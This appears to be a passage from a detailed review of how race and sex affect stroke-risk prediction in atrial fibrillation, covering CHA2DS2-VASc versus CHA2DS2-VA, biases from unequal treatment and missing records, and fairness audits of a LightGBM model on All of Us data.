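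Some hospitals may have no gap. In *Impact of traditional risk factors for the outcomes of atrial fibrillation*, Shih, Ledezma and colleagues (2020) read the charts of 508 patients at a Chicago hospital and found that 57% of Black patients, 60% of White patients and 66% of Hispanic patients were on an anticoagulant. But with about 140 patients in each group, the margin of error on the Black–White difference is around 12 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a gap as large as the one in Boston.

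Other illnesses explain part of the difference in strokes. In the VA, 23.9% of Black patients had heart failure and 17.2% had kidney disease, compared with 13.8% and 9.3% of White patients. Researchers can adjust for such diagnoses, but usually only as present or absent, so a patient with controlled blood pressure and one with dangerously high blood pressure both count as having hypertension. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Utilization and Outcomes of Catheter Ablation*, a 2026 review, attributes much of the higher stroke risk in Black patients to uncontrolled illness.

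Adjusting for illness at the start also misses illness that develops later. In one cohort, CHA2DS2-VASc scores increased sooner in Black patients than in White patients (hazard ratio 1.44, 1.33 to 1.57), according to Healio's *Stroke risk in AF may increase more in certain groups* (2019). Two patients with the same score at diagnosis may therefore have different risks a few years later, though this should matter less over one year.

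Mahawish and colleagues know of no biological mechanism linked to ethnicity that would raise the risk of stroke in AF. They cite REGARDS, a US study of stroke in the general population, in which standard risk factors and socioeconomic conditions explained only half the excess stroke risk among Black participants. The rest could come from risk factors that researchers measured badly or not at all.

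### How unequal treatment enters a model

Suppose two groups have the same untreated risk of 4% a year, and a drug cuts that risk by 65%. In group A 80% of patients take the drug, and in group B 50% do. The observed stroke rates are:

Group A: $4\% \times (0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.35) = 1.92\%$

Group B: $4\% \times (0.50 + 0.50 \times 0.35) = 2.70\%$

A model trained with data on patients' group, or on a proxy such as postal code, will predict a 41% higher stroke risk for group B. That difference is correct for strokes under current care but wrong for untreated risk. Applying a 2% treatment threshold to these predictions would mean treating group B but not group A. If doctors then stopped the drug in group A, strokes there would rise from about 19 to 40 per 1,000 patients a year.

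In this example the error harms the better-treated group, which in the United States would usually be White patients. The error could also undo an attempt to treat Black patients better. If a hospital raises the share of its Black patients on an anticoagulant from 50% to 80%, their stroke rate falls. A model retrained on the new records would lower their predicted risk below the treatment threshold and recommend against the anticoagulants that had reduced their strokes.

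Developers can correct for treatment if they know how many patients in each group take the drug and how well it works for them. Dividing 1.92% by 0.48 and 2.70% by 0.675 gives 4% in both cases. Using the average treatment rate of 65% for everyone, however, gives 3.3% for group A and 4.7% for group B, so a false difference remains. (A model that leaves out race and everything related to it would predict 2.31% for both groups if they were equally large, and would then seem to underestimate the risk of group B.)

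In Jackson and colleagues' data, 52.6% of White patients and 43.9% of Black patients got an anticoagulant, a smaller gap than 80% against 50%. If untreated risk were equal and the drug worked equally well in both groups, Black patients would have about 9% more strokes. If warfarin control were so poor that treatment prevented only 55% of strokes in Black patients, the excess would be 15%. The adjusted excess in Medicare was 46%. Unequal anticoagulation is therefore a source of error, but it probably explains less than half of the difference in strokes. The rest is probably mostly a real difference in untreated risk, whatever its causes, and partly a result of how doctors diagnose and record AF and stroke.

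Treatment patterns also change quickly. In 2011, Black patients were much more likely than White patients to start on warfarin, but Reynolds and colleagues found that this difference had disappeared by 2019. A model trained on records from 2011 would have learned from the earlier pattern.

### AF and strokes that go unrecorded

Studies consistently find less AF in Black people than in White people, even though Black people have more hypertension and heart failure. In UK Biobank the adjusted hazard ratio for developing AF was 0.60 (0.49 to 0.74). *Epidemiology of atrial fibrillation in the All of Us Research Program* (Alonso, Alam and colleagues, 2022) found a ratio of 0.55 (0.40 to 0.76) in the health records of US volunteers.

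Doctors may miss more AF in Black patients, which could explain some of the racial difference in AF rates, but not all of it. Frimodt-Møller and colleagues point to studies that looked for AF in everyone in the same way, with electrocardiograms at research visits or with pacemakers that record continuously. The difference persisted in those studies.

AF is missing from many health records. Of the All of Us participants with both a health record and a completed survey, 1,278 said a doctor had told them they had AF, but the health records of 561 (44%) did not show it. Some of the 561 may have been mistaken or been diagnosed elsewhere. The counts are not split by race, so they do not show whether Black participants' records are less complete.

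Uneven detection of AF can make stroke rates seem to differ between groups with the same true risk. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people with AF, half with an untreated stroke risk of 2% a year and half with a risk of 6%. In the first group, doctors diagnose 90% of people at each risk level, so the diagnosed patients have an average risk of 4%. In the second, they diagnose 90% of the high-risk people, who are often in hospital, but only 50% of the others. Without treatment, these 700 diagnosed patients would have 32 strokes a year, a rate of 4.6%. The second group therefore seems to have a 14% higher risk, which happens to match the adjusted excess in the VA. Adjusting for recorded illnesses would remove some of this false difference, but not the part due to the severity of those illnesses. The 300 people without a diagnosis are worse off, since no doctor will calculate their stroke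 risk.

Strokes missing from medical records make the labels used to train a model inaccurate. If two groups each have a true stroke rate of 4%, but the records capture 90% of strokes in one group and 75% in the other, the observed rates are 3.6% and 3.0%. A model trained on these records would underestimate risk in both groups, and more so in the group with poorer records. An audit that used the same records would not detect the error.

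In the VA, this problem may have had the opposite effect. Essien and colleagues could count only strokes that VA staff recorded. Veterans aged 65 or over can usually use Medicare at other hospitals, and only 14.9% of the White veterans were under 65, compared with 36.4% of the Black veterans. Black veterans were also more likely to live in large cities and to have their AF diagnosed at a VA medical center. If Black veterans went to VA hospitals for strokes more often than White veterans, the records would exaggerate the gap.

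### Adding race to the clinical score

Because race predicts stroke in US data, some researchers have proposed adding it to the clinical score. Kabra and colleagues developed CHA2DS2-VASc-R, which adds one point for Black patients, and tested it in Medicare claims. Healio's *Addition of black ethnicity to CHA2DS2-VASc score improves stroke prediction* (2016) reports that they found race to be a stronger predictor than heart failure, hypertension, diabetes or vascular disease, each of which already adds a point. But the c-statistic rose only from 0.60 to 0.61.

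According to M3 India's *CHA2DS2-VASc score and stroke prediction in atrial fibrillation* (2018), another team found that adding race and ethnicity to CHA2DS2-VASc did not improve stroke prediction among 267,419 patients in a commercial insurance database, 8.5% of whom were Black. The score ranked patients about equally well within the White, Black and Hispanic groups, though Black patients had more strokes. *Refining the CHA2DS2VASc risk stratification scheme* reports that CHA2DS2-VA also performed consistently across ethnic groups in Britain.

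These results do not show that the score predicts the right level of risk for Black patients. When fewer than one patient in ten is Black, raising the predicted risk of all Black patients by 40% changes the order of few pairs of patients, so the overall c-statistic barely changes, and the ranking within each group stays the same. An underestimate would appear in calibration, as more strokes among Black patients than the score predicts.

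An extra point would make little difference to the patients in Jackson and colleagues' study. All of them already had a score of at least 2, yet more than half of the Black patients had no anticoagulant. The point could matter for younger patients with few other risk factors. Suppose a White man has an untreated risk of 1.4% a year. If the whole 46% excess in Medicare reflected untreated risk, a Black man with the same score would have a risk of 2.0%, which meets the US guideline's threshold for its strongest recommendation. With the 14% excess from the VA, his risk would be 1.6%, and treatment would be only "reasonable".

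A score can be adapted to a local population without adding an ethnicity item. Mahawish and colleagues cite researchers in Taiwan who gave a point for age from 50 to 74 instead of 65 to 74 and reported better prediction of ischemic stroke there. Another problem with a race point is that it assigns the same extra risk to Black patients in Boston, Alabama and London, even though local treatment and living conditions may cause part of that risk.

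## Whether sex belongs in the stroke score

CHA2DS2-VASc has given women an extra point since 2010. Women with AF have more strokes than men, but they are also several years older on average and more often have high blood pressure, and the score already counts both. A separate point for sex makes sense only if women have more strokes than men of the same age with the same illnesses. They probably did in the early 2000s, by about a fifth, but in recent data the excess is a tenth or less and may be zero.

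### Where the point came from

In *Refining clinical risk stratification for predicting stroke*, Lip, Nieuwlaat and colleagues (2010) tested the new score on 1,084 patients from a survey of cardiology practices in 35 countries. None were taking an anticoagulant at the start. Within a year, 16 of the 442 women (3.6%) and 9 of the 642 men (1.4%) had a stroke or an embolism, including emboli in the lungs. After adjustment for age and illnesses, the odds ratio for women compared with men was 2.53 (confidence interval 1.08 to 5.92).

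Twenty-five events are too few to determine which items belong in a score. Female sex was the only statistically significant predictor in that analysis. Age over 75 and an earlier stroke were not significant, although larger studies leave no doubt that both matter. The survey also lacked one-year records of strokes and emboli for almost a third of the eligible patients.

The point for female sex also rested on older cohorts. In *Assessment of female sex as a risk factor in atrial fibrillation*, Friberg, Benson and colleagues (2012) report hazard ratios for women of 1.9 in the Framingham study and 1.5 in ATRIA. Those studies adjusted for only five and seven other factors. NICE, the British institute that writes national treatment guidelines, reviewed eleven studies. Five found a higher risk in women and six found no difference. NICE saw no clear biological reason for a difference and left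 sex out of its own scheme. Researchers have since proposed hormones, heart structure and unequal care as causes, but have not established how much each contributes.

### Age and other illnesses

Friberg and colleagues followed 100,802 Swedish patients who were not on warfarin and counted 7,221 ischemic strokes, about 20 times as many as in ATRIA. Women had a stroke rate of 6.2% a year and men 4.2%, a hazard ratio of 1.47. But the women were older on average (81 versus 75). Adjusting for 35 factors reduced the ratio to 1.18 (95% interval 1.12 to 1.24), so most of the gap came from age and illness.

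Women's excess risk also differed by age group. Before adjustment, the hazard ratio for women was 1.09 (0.86 to 1.39) under age 65, 1.04 (0.91 to 1.20) from 65 to 74, and 1.24 (1.18 to 1.30) at 75 and over. Among patients under 65 with no other risk factor, 0.7% of women and 0.5% of men had a stroke each year, a difference that chance could explain.

A Danish study of 239,671 patients, *Female Sex Is a Risk Modifier Rather Than a Risk Factor* (2018), found a one-year risk of 0.5% in both sexes at a CHA2DS2-VA score of 0. Women had a clearly higher risk only at scores of 2 or more. In the title, "risk modifier" means that female sex adds to the risk from other factors but causes little or none by itself.

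Part of this pattern is arithmetic. If women had 20% more strokes than men at every level of risk, an annual risk of 0.5% for men would correspond to 0.6% for women, or one extra stroke per 1,000 women a year. At an annual risk of 6% for men, the same ratio would mean 12 extra strokes per 1,000 women. A study could easily miss the first difference and detect the second. To show that sex acts as a risk modifier, researchers have to show that the ratio changes with the level of risk.

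McGarvey, Lunn and colleagues (2026), in *Female Sex Is Not a Uniform Risk Factor in Atrial Fibrillation*, looked for such a change in TriNetX, an international network of hospital records. They matched women and men who took no anticoagulant and had no risk factor in the score except age. The hazard ratio for women was 1.20 (0.91 to 1.59) under 65 and 0.91 (0.68 to 1.21) from 65 to 74. At 75 and over it was 1.24 (1.09 to 1.42), or one extra stroke per 629 women per year.

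However, the ratio did not rise with illness. Among people over 75 with one additional risk factor, it was 1.07 (1.01 to 1.12). The evidence that the excess depends on age is therefore better than the evidence that it depends on other illnesses. The age result still needs some caution, because "75 and over" has no upper limit and women in that group tend to be older than the men. A small error in matching for age could produce a small excess of strokes among the women.

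### A shrinking gap

*Ischaemic stroke in women with atrial fibrillation* (Teppo, Airaksinen and colleagues, 2024) used national hospital and primary care registers to follow all 229,565 people who developed AF in Finland from 2007 to 2018. Women had 21.1 strokes per 1,000 patient-years and men had 14.9, a ratio of 1.42. Adjusting for age, illnesses, income and anticoagulant use reduced the ratio to 1.02. In 2007–2008, women's adjusted rate was 20% to 30% higher than men's, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant by the end of the period. The pattern was similar when the analysis included only time without an anticoagulant.

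Danish data provide weaker support. Nielsen, Brøndum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk of stroke in male and female patients with atrial fibrillation*, studied 158,982 patients who were not on an anticoagulant a month after diagnosis. Women's risk of stroke relative to men's fell from 1.16 in 1997–2000 to 1.05 in 2017–2020, but the confidence interval for the later estimate (0.86 to 1.25) includes the earlier one, and the trend was not statistically significant (P = 0.66).

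In the largest study, *Temporal Trends in the Association Between Female Sex and Ischemic Stroke* (Mills, Bucci and colleagues, 2025), the excess shrank but did not disappear. The study also used TriNetX and compared 1.2 million untreated patients. For 2015–2019 the adjusted risk ratio was 1.09 (1.06 to 1.13).

| Study | Country and period | Patients | Strokes in women vs men, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
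| Friberg and colleagues | Sweden, 2005–2008 | 100,802 | 1.18 (1.12–1.24) |
| Teppo and colleagues | Finland, 2007–2018 | 229,565 | 1.02 (0.99–1.06) |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Denmark, 2017–2020 | 13,017 | 1.05 (0.86–1.25) |
| Mills and colleagues | international, 2015–2019 | 716,913 | 1.09 (1.06–1.13) |

Mills and colleagues suggest that Finland may be ahead of other countries in reducing inequality between the sexes. They may also have inflated the ratio by leaving out anyone who received an anticoagulant prescription in the year after diagnosis, which removes many patients whose stroke led to treatment. If doctors start treatment after a stroke less often in women, more of the women's strokes stay in the data. The recorded stroke risk among men also rose from 1.13% in 2000–2004 to 3.55% in 2015–2019 while deaths fell, which looks at least partly like a change in record-keeping.

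The Finnish result has its own weakness. In 2017–2018, 68% of patients left the untreated group within a year by starting an anticoagulant, compared with 20% in 2007–2008. Those who remained untreated in the later years were an unusual group, so the sex difference among them may not match the difference all patients would have without treatment.

For an individual, the disagreement between these studies is minor. A 9% increase on a stroke risk of 1.5% a year is one extra stroke a year per 740 women. One point on CHA2DS2-VASc implies a much larger increase. In Finland in 2017–2018, untreated patients with a score of 2 had 2.6 strokes per 100 patient-years, and those with a score of 3 had 4.1, which is 58% higher. Usha Tedrow, a cardiologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, told The Hospitalist that the score counts being a woman as much as having heart failure, though the increase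 in risk is not the same.

### What the guidelines advise

The ESC removed the point for female sex in 2024, reasoning that it complicates decisions and does not fit people who are nonbinary, transgender or taking gender-affirming hormones. *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation*, a review of the evidence, describes the removal as expert consensus with the lowest evidence level (C). Australia and New Zealand had already adopted CHA2DS2-VA, which omits sex, in 2018. The US guideline keeps the point but sets each cut-off one point higher for women.

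The two rules can be compared by giving a man and a woman the same age and illnesses:

| Both patients | CHA2DS2-VASc, man / woman | US advice | CHA2DS2-VA, both | European advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 60, no other risk factor | 0 / 1 | no anticoagulant for either | 0 | no anticoagulant for either |
| Age 60, hypertension | 1 / 2 | reasonable for both | 1 | consider for both |
| Age 68, hypertension | 2 / 3 | recommended for both | 2 | recommended for both |

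The man and the woman get the same advice in every row, and the two guidelines differ only in wording. The American rule adds one to the woman's score and one to her cut-off, which cancel out. Any man over 65 qualifies for an anticoagulant under the US guideline, with a score of 1, although McGarvey and colleagues worry that the guideline leads to overtreatment of women because any woman over 65 qualifies.

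The advice can differ when a doctor uses the US guideline's percentages instead of its cut-offs. With the Finnish rates for 2017–2018, the 60-year-old man with hypertension has a CHA2DS2-VASc score of 1 and a stroke rate of 1.1% a year, so treatment is "reasonable". The woman has a score of 2 and a rate of 2.6%, which is above the 2% threshold for the strongest recommendation. CHA2DS2-VA gives both a rate of 1.5%. If women have 9% more strokes, the true rates would be about 1.4% for him and 1.6% for her, and both should get the weaker recommendation.

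A doctor can also forget that the cut-offs differ. A doctor who applied the men's cut-off of 2 to everyone would give the strongest recommendation for anticoagulation to women with a CHA2DS2-VASc score of exactly 2, who made up 10.7% of the women in the Finnish registers. Friberg and colleagues described a similar mistake with an earlier European guideline, which some doctors took to mean that a healthy 45-year-old woman with AF needed an anticoagulant but a healthy man of the same age did not. The opposite mistake, applying the women's cut-off of 3 to a CHA2DS2-VA score, would leave some women without a drug they need.

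### How many patients change category

Studies of reclassification can overstate the effect of switching to CHA2DS2-VA. *Stroke Risk Stratification in Incident Atrial Fibrillation* examined 3,370 people with newly diagnosed AF and found that 3.2% of the women had a CHA2DS2-VA score below 2. The share was small because the patients' mean age was 80, and being 75 or older alone adds 2 points.

In *Clinical implications of the recalibrated CHA₂DS₂-VA score for women after ischemic stroke*, 11 of 81 women who had AF and a stroke had a CHA₂DS₂-VA score of 0 or 1, compared with 1 of 80 men. The sex-specific cut-offs would have missed the same 11 women, because their CHA₂DS₂-VASc scores were 1 or 2 and the American cut-off for women is 3. The finding therefore suggests that both rules overlook some women at risk, but the evidence is weak because there were so few patients.

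### Comparing the scores on records

Teppo, Lip and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing CHA2DS2-VA and CHA2DS2-VASc scores for stroke risk stratification*, tested the two scores in 144,879 untreated Finnish patients, of whom 3,936 had a stroke within a year. They ignored strokes in the first 14 days and stopped follow-up when a patient started an anticoagulant. The two scores had nearly the same c-statistics throughout the study period, and their decision curves almost overlapped. In the last four years of the study, CHA2DS2-VA had a slight advantage at risk thresholds below 2% a year, the range that matters most for treatment.

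The team also calculated a net reclassification index, which measures whether a new score moves patients to more suitable risk categories. It adds the net share of stroke patients who move up a category to the net share of stroke-free patients who move down. With category boundaries at 1% and 2% a year, the index was −0.118 in 2007–2008, in favor of CHA2DS2-VASc, and +0.070 in 2017–2018, in favor of CHA2DS2-VA.

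A new score can have an index of +0.070 without preventing more strokes. If it moves 12% of stroke-free patients and 5% of stroke patients to a lower category, the index is 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07, but more of the people who later have a stroke would go untreated. The comparison also assigned the same risk to men and women with the same CHA2DS2-VASc score, so it tested the sex point without the separate cut-offs that US doctors are supposed to use with it.

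British data show similar results. Yoshimura and colleagues found the two scores equally good at predicting strokes and emboli in a large UK registry, according to *Sex differences in the initiation of antithrombotic therapy*, a study of German patients. Champsi and colleagues found that CHA2DS2-VA did better in 78,851 British patients, according to *Assessment of Blood Endothelial Cell Biomarkers in Women and Men*. But the outcome Champsi and colleagues used combined strokes and emboli with death from any cause. In Mills and colleagues' data for 2015–2019, women had 11% fewer deaths than matched men. A point for female sex can make a score worse at predicting death even if women have more strokes, so this result is weak evidence of whether the point helps to predict stroke.

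The most recent comparison comes from Auckland. Mahawish, Krishnamurthi and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Refinement and Atrial Fibrillation Type in Stroke Risk Stratification*, compared 300 people with AF who had a stroke or TIA within a year with 1,608 who did not. They fitted a logistic regression to the items of CHA2DS2-VASc and then changed its demographic items one at a time:

- all the usual items: AUROC 0.68
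- without female sex: 0.68 (P = 0.65 for the difference)
- with ethnicity added: 0.68 (P = 0.33)
- with age entered in other ways: 0.68
- with the type of AF added (intermittent or persistent): 0.71 (P = 0.015)

The ordinary points score had an AUROC of 0.63, so fitting the weights seems to matter more than whether sex is included. Part of the gain from fitting may come from anticoagulant use, which the regressions also accounted for. The test of ethnicity is weaker than the test of sex because the team deliberately chose controls from each ethnic group, which changes how ethnicity relates to stroke in the data.

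As with race, a small difference in risk barely changes AUROC. If half of all patients are women and they have 20% more strokes than men, a model that uses only sex has an AUROC of 0.52. Adding sex to a model that already includes age and illnesses would usually raise AUROC even less. The Auckland result is therefore consistent both with sex having no effect and with the higher risk in women that Mills and colleagues found. Because the Auckland study is a case-control study, it also cannot show whether the predicted risks are accurate for women and for men.

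### Whether women get less treatment

In Sweden in 2005–2008, 36% of women with AF and 44% of men were taking warfarin. In Denmark, women were less likely than men to start an anticoagulant in every period from 1997 to 2020. In the Finnish registers, 71.5% of women and 69.5% of men started one. But 85% of the Finnish women were at high risk of stroke, compared with 70% of the men, so one would expect a larger gap.

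None of these percentages compares women and men at equal risk, and the usual adjustment for CHA2DS2-VASc score can mislead. A woman with hypertension and a man with hypertension and diabetes both score 2. If diabetes raises the risk of stroke more than female sex does, doctors have a good reason to treat the man more often, but adjusting for the score will make the woman look undertreated. This may partly explain the low adjusted odds for women in the Boston data. Comparing people with the same CHA2DS2-VA score avoids the problem. Nielsen and colleagues cite a Tasmanian study that did this and still found that women were treated less often, at scores of 0, 1, and 2 or more.

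More recent European registries show a smaller gap or none. In GLORIA-AF, doctors prescribed an anticoagulant to 88.5% of European women and 83.6% of European men with one risk factor besides sex. Where a gap remains, age may contribute, since doctors hesitate to prescribe anticoagulants to very old patients. The German study also mentions that primary care doctors, who prescribe differently from specialists, manage a larger share of the women.

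Supporters of the sex point see it as protection against undertreatment because it keeps doctors aware that women with AF have strokes, which tend to be more severe than men's. The Tasmanian researchers feared that CHA2DS2-VA would make doctors less aware of women's risk. Mills and colleagues suggest that the point itself may have helped to narrow the gap in strokes, in which case removing it could widen the gap again.

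There is little direct evidence that the point for female sex reminds clinicians to treat women. Between 2009–2012 and 2013–2016, as CHA2DS2-VASc and DOACs came into use, the share of Danish patients who started an anticoagulant rose from 14.5% to 26.1% among women and from 18.0% to 30.4% among men. The gap grew from 3.5 to 4.3 percentage points, although women gained slightly more in relative terms. If the point had been a strong reminder, women should have caught up more. With separate cut-offs for men and women, the point cannot qualify a woman for treatment unless a man with the same illnesses also qualifies. Its benefit would therefore have to come from raising awareness, which a guideline could do with a sentence about undertreatment. On the present evidence, CHA2DS2-VA is the better bedside score, mainly because it gives the same advice with less room for error.

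### Sex in a learned model

Logistic regression can give female sex whatever weight fits the data, rather than a whole point or none. A 9% excess corresponds to a weight of about 0.09, roughly half the 0.16 that GARFIELD-AF gives to hypertension. The Finnish ratio of 1.02 corresponds to a weight of 0.02. Boosted trees could also learn that sex matters only after age 75.

They would need a great deal of data to do so. McGarvey and colleagues' result for people over 75 without other risk factors came from 127,148 patients and 858 strokes, and its confidence interval was still wide. A model trained on 100 or 200 strokes will mostly learn chance differences between the sexes, like the odds ratio of 2.53 that came from 25 events in 2010. The study design can also hide an effect. Gao and colleagues matched their stroke and comparison groups on sex, so among the patients with low scores used to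 train their models, 65.9% of each group were men, and no model could learn from those data whether women have more strokes.

Unequal treatment can produce a false effect of sex, just as it can for race. If both sexes had the same untreated risk, but 60% of women and 70% of men took a drug that prevents 65% of strokes, a model would predict 12% more strokes in women. That is more than the excess Mills and colleagues found in untreated women.

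A model that leaves out sex can still pick up part of its effect through inputs correlated with it, such as age. Suppose women's stroke risk is 20% higher than men's at every age, and a model uses only age. At 60, women make up 30% of the patients, and the risks are 1.0% for men and 1.2% for women. At 85, women make up 65%, and the risks are 5.0% and 6.0%. The best the model can do is predict the average risk at each age, which is 1.06% at 60 and 5.65% at 85. These predictions overstate the effect of age, because the older group contains more women. They are also too low for women and too high for men.

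A model with more inputs can partly infer a patient's sex. In the Finnish registers, 6.3% of men and 1.6% of women had an alcohol use disorder, and blood tests such as hemoglobin also differ between the sexes. A flexible model could use these differences to recover some of the effect of sex, which would then be harder to inspect than a single weight.

Some inputs also mean different things in women and men. The same level of creatinine, a waste product measured to check the kidneys, usually indicates worse kidney function in a woman, because women have less muscle on average. A model that uses raw creatinine but not sex may underestimate kidney disease in women, and therefore their stroke risk, even if sex itself does not affect that risk. Developers who leave sex out of a model therefore still need it in their test data to check calibration separately for women and men.

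## Fairness tests of one model on the All of Us records

Researchers need records with enough strokes in each group to check a stroke model separately for Black and White patients and for women and men. Some US researchers use All of Us, a federal research program that collects health records and survey answers from volunteers and recruits people whom earlier studies left out. Alonso and colleagues found that AF varies with age, sex and race in All of Us much as it does in other US studies, so the volunteers with AF are not obviously unusual. Three studies have used these records to build or test essentially the same model of two-year stroke risk. Their AUROCs are fairly close, but the gaps between groups are more than three times as large in one of the two later studies as in the other.

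### The model and its three fairness steps

Gao, Mar and colleagues (2024), in *Fair prediction of 2-year stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation*, started from the predictors used in CHADS2 and CHA2DS2-VASc and fitted boosted trees to them with LightGBM, a program similar to XGBoost. The model's AUROC was above 0.80, compared with near 0.70 for the two scores, a gain at the upper end of what the sounder studies of other cohorts have found. The model probably used much more than a checklist of illnesses, since a later replication that followed the same method had 385 features, including blood pressure, cholesterol and groups of related diagnoses, drugs and procedures.

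Most of the patients available for training were White, which is a problem when developers tune a model. Tuning means choosing settings, such as the number and depth of the trees, by testing them on patients held back from the fitting. In ordinary cross-validation, developers hold back each part of the training data in turn and choose the settings with the best average result. If only 9% of the patients are Black, the chosen settings can still rank Black patients inaccurately.

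Gao, Mar and colleagues therefore made three changes. They tuned the model on a more representative set of patients, from Pennsylvania and Texas, where a larger share of the participants with AF were Black than in the other training states. They also considered the difference in AUROC between groups when choosing the settings, and they set a separate "high risk" cut-off for each group.

A model can have a smaller difference in AUROC between groups yet rank patients in both groups less accurately. For example, one choice of settings might give an AUROC of 0.82 in White patients and 0.76 in Black patients, while another gives 0.77 and 0.75. The difference is also hard to measure. In the replications, the training states had 809 Black patients, who at the average rate would have had about 58 strokes. Even if all 809 had lived in Pennsylvania and Texas, the margin of error on their AUROC would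 be about ±0.07, so a difference of 0.06 from White patients could easily be chance.

For the cut-offs, the team used Youden's J statistic:

$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$

The chosen cut-off is the one with the highest $J$. For model 1 in the earlier table of eight patients, a cut-off of 28% flags both patients who had strokes and one of the six who did not, so $J$ is 1 + 0.83 − 1 = 0.83. No other cut-off gives a higher $J$.

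With well-calibrated predictions, this rule has a simple consequence. Let $\pi$ be a group's stroke rate. Flagging one more patient with a risk of $p$ raises sensitivity in proportion to $p/\pi$ and lowers specificity in proportion to $(1-p)/(1-\pi)$. The gain is larger than the loss exactly when $p > \pi$, so the best cut-off is the group's own average risk. If 8% of White patients and 11% of Black patients have a stroke within two years, a White patient with a risk of 9% counts as high risk and a Black patient with a risk of 10% does not. (Whether a treatment decision should work this way is a separate question.)

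Both of these cut-offs are also far above the guidelines' treatment thresholds, yet most of the patients they flag will not have a stroke. Hsu and colleagues used a Youden cut-off for their neural network in Taipei. It flagged 63% of the patients who had a stroke or TIA, but only 9% of all flagged patients had one.

The test set was stricter than the random split many studies use. Gao, Mar and colleagues trained the model on patients from six states in 2018 and 2019 and tested it on patients from Florida, Michigan, Georgia, Illinois and Alabama in 2020 and 2021. They chose test states with larger shares of Black patients, which makes it easier to measure performance in that group. They report that the three steps made the model fairer than conventional cross-validation did. All of Us later featured the study in its research highlights, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *BMI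 Research Paper Highlighted in All of Us publication* (2026).

### Three ways to measure a gap

The usual measures of fairness can give very different results for the same predictions. The table has 400 invented patients in four intersectional subgroups (groups defined by more than one trait). "Flagged" means the model labelled the patient high risk.

| Subgroup | Patients with a later stroke | Of these, flagged | Stroke-free patients | Of these, flagged |
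|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 10 | 5 | 90 | 27 |
| Black men | 10 | 9 | 90 | 27 |
| White women | 10 | 9 | 90 | 18 |
| White men | 10 | 5 | 90 | 9 |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of all patients flagged. The model flagged 68 of 200 Black patients (34%) and 41 of 200 White patients (20.5%), so the gap by race is 0.135.

Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of patients with a later stroke whom the model flagged. The equal opportunity gap is the difference in sensitivity between groups. The model flagged 14 of 20 such patients in each group, Black and White, so the gap is zero.

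Equalized odds requires groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. The false positive rate, the share of stroke-free patients whom the model flagged, is 54 of 180 (30%) for Black patients and 27 of 180 (15%) for White patients. Some researchers report only the gap between groups in false positive rate, here 0.15, and others report the larger of the true positive and false positive gaps.

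| Gap | By race | By sex | Across the four subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.135 | 0.045 | 0.22 |
| Equal opportunity | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Equalized odds, false positives only | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Equalized odds, larger of the two gaps | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The last column compares the subgroups with the highest and lowest rates. The model caught nine of ten strokes in Black men and White women but five of ten in Black women and White men. These differences cancel out when one compares all Black patients with all White patients, or all women with all men. Auditors look at intersectional subgroups to find problems like this.

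The gap across subgroups defined by both race and sex can never be smaller than the gap by race or by sex alone. The rate for all Black patients is an average of the rates for Black women and Black men, so it lies between them, and the same holds for every other group. *FairLogue* (2026), which introduced a toolkit for intersectional audits, emphasizes that such audits found much larger disparities than audits of one trait at a time. But arithmetic guarantees some increase, and splitting patients into smaller groups adds more through chance. An intersectional gap is informative only if it is larger than chance would produce.

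All three measures also ignore calibration. Halving every risk and every cut-off would leave all the gaps unchanged.

### The FairLogue replication

Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue*, rebuilt the cohort and the LightGBM model from All of Us data. Their cohort had 11,160 participants with AF, 8,777 from the development states and 2,383 from the test states. The mean age was 67 in both sets. Black participants made up 9% of the development set and 28% of the test set. Within two years, 7.11% of the development patients and 14.81% of the test patients had a recorded stroke.

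They kept the tuning on AUROC differences and the group-specific thresholds. The model had an AUROC of 0.759, clearly below the original, and these gaps:

| Gap | By race | By gender | Race and gender together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.131 | 0.015 | 0.138 |
| Equalized odds, false positives only | 0.101 | 0.013 | 0.103 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.094 |

Of 1,000 stroke-free patients in each racial group, the model would wrongly flag about 100 more in one group than in the other. Souligne and Subbian call the model's disparities minimal, which understates this gap. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the cohort had well over 1,000 stroke-free Black patients, which puts the margin of error at around ±0.02, or 20 per 1,000.

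The demographic parity gap is harder to judge. If one group has more strokes, an accurate model should flag more of its members, and Essien and colleagues found a 14% higher adjusted risk in Black veterans. But the published gaps have no plus or minus sign, so they don't show which group the model flagged more often.

The equal opportunity gaps are calculated from far fewer people. If strokes were equally common in all groups, about 130 of the 977 patients with a stroke would be Black, roughly 65 women and 65 men. If the model's true sensitivity were 70% in every group, the measured gap by race would have a margin of error of about ±0.08, so the reported gap of 0.018 is compatible with no difference and also with a difference that would matter to patients. Across the four subgroups, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.09, close to the reported 0.094.

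Souligne and Subbian say the gaps are for the full cohort. If that cohort includes the development patients, nearly four fifths of the people in the audit came from the states where the team fitted and tuned the model. Gaps measured on such patients tend to look smaller than they would in new patients.

### Comparison with random group membership

Souligne and Subbian also compared the gaps with those expected if group membership were random. The basic idea is to keep each patient's outcome and label, assign the patients to subgroups at random, and measure the gaps again. Repeating this many times gives the range of gaps that chance can produce. In the invented table, dividing the 40 stroke patients at random into four groups of ten gives an equal opportunity gap of 0.40 or more about a third of the time, so a gap of 0.40 is weak evidence of a real difference.

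FairLogue's version also uses the patients' other recorded characteristics. It reports the average and largest amounts by which the real differences in error rates exceed those under random group membership, and it treats an excess of up to 0.1 as acceptable. For the stroke model, all of these values were close to zero.

Souligne and Subbian got a different result when they used the method on a second model, which predicts bleeding in people taking a common type of antidepressant. The average unfairness for negative predictions was between 0.14 and 0.315, though the confidence intervals for the subgroups' error rates still overlapped substantially.

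They infer from the near-zero result for stroke that the disparities probably come from other patient characteristics linked to race and gender, not from direct discrimination by the model. This is a reasonable explanation of the false positive gap by race, because Black patients with AF more often have heart failure and kidney disease, and a model that uses these illnesses will flag more Black patients. The equal opportunity gap is about as large as chance would produce, so it may need no explanation.

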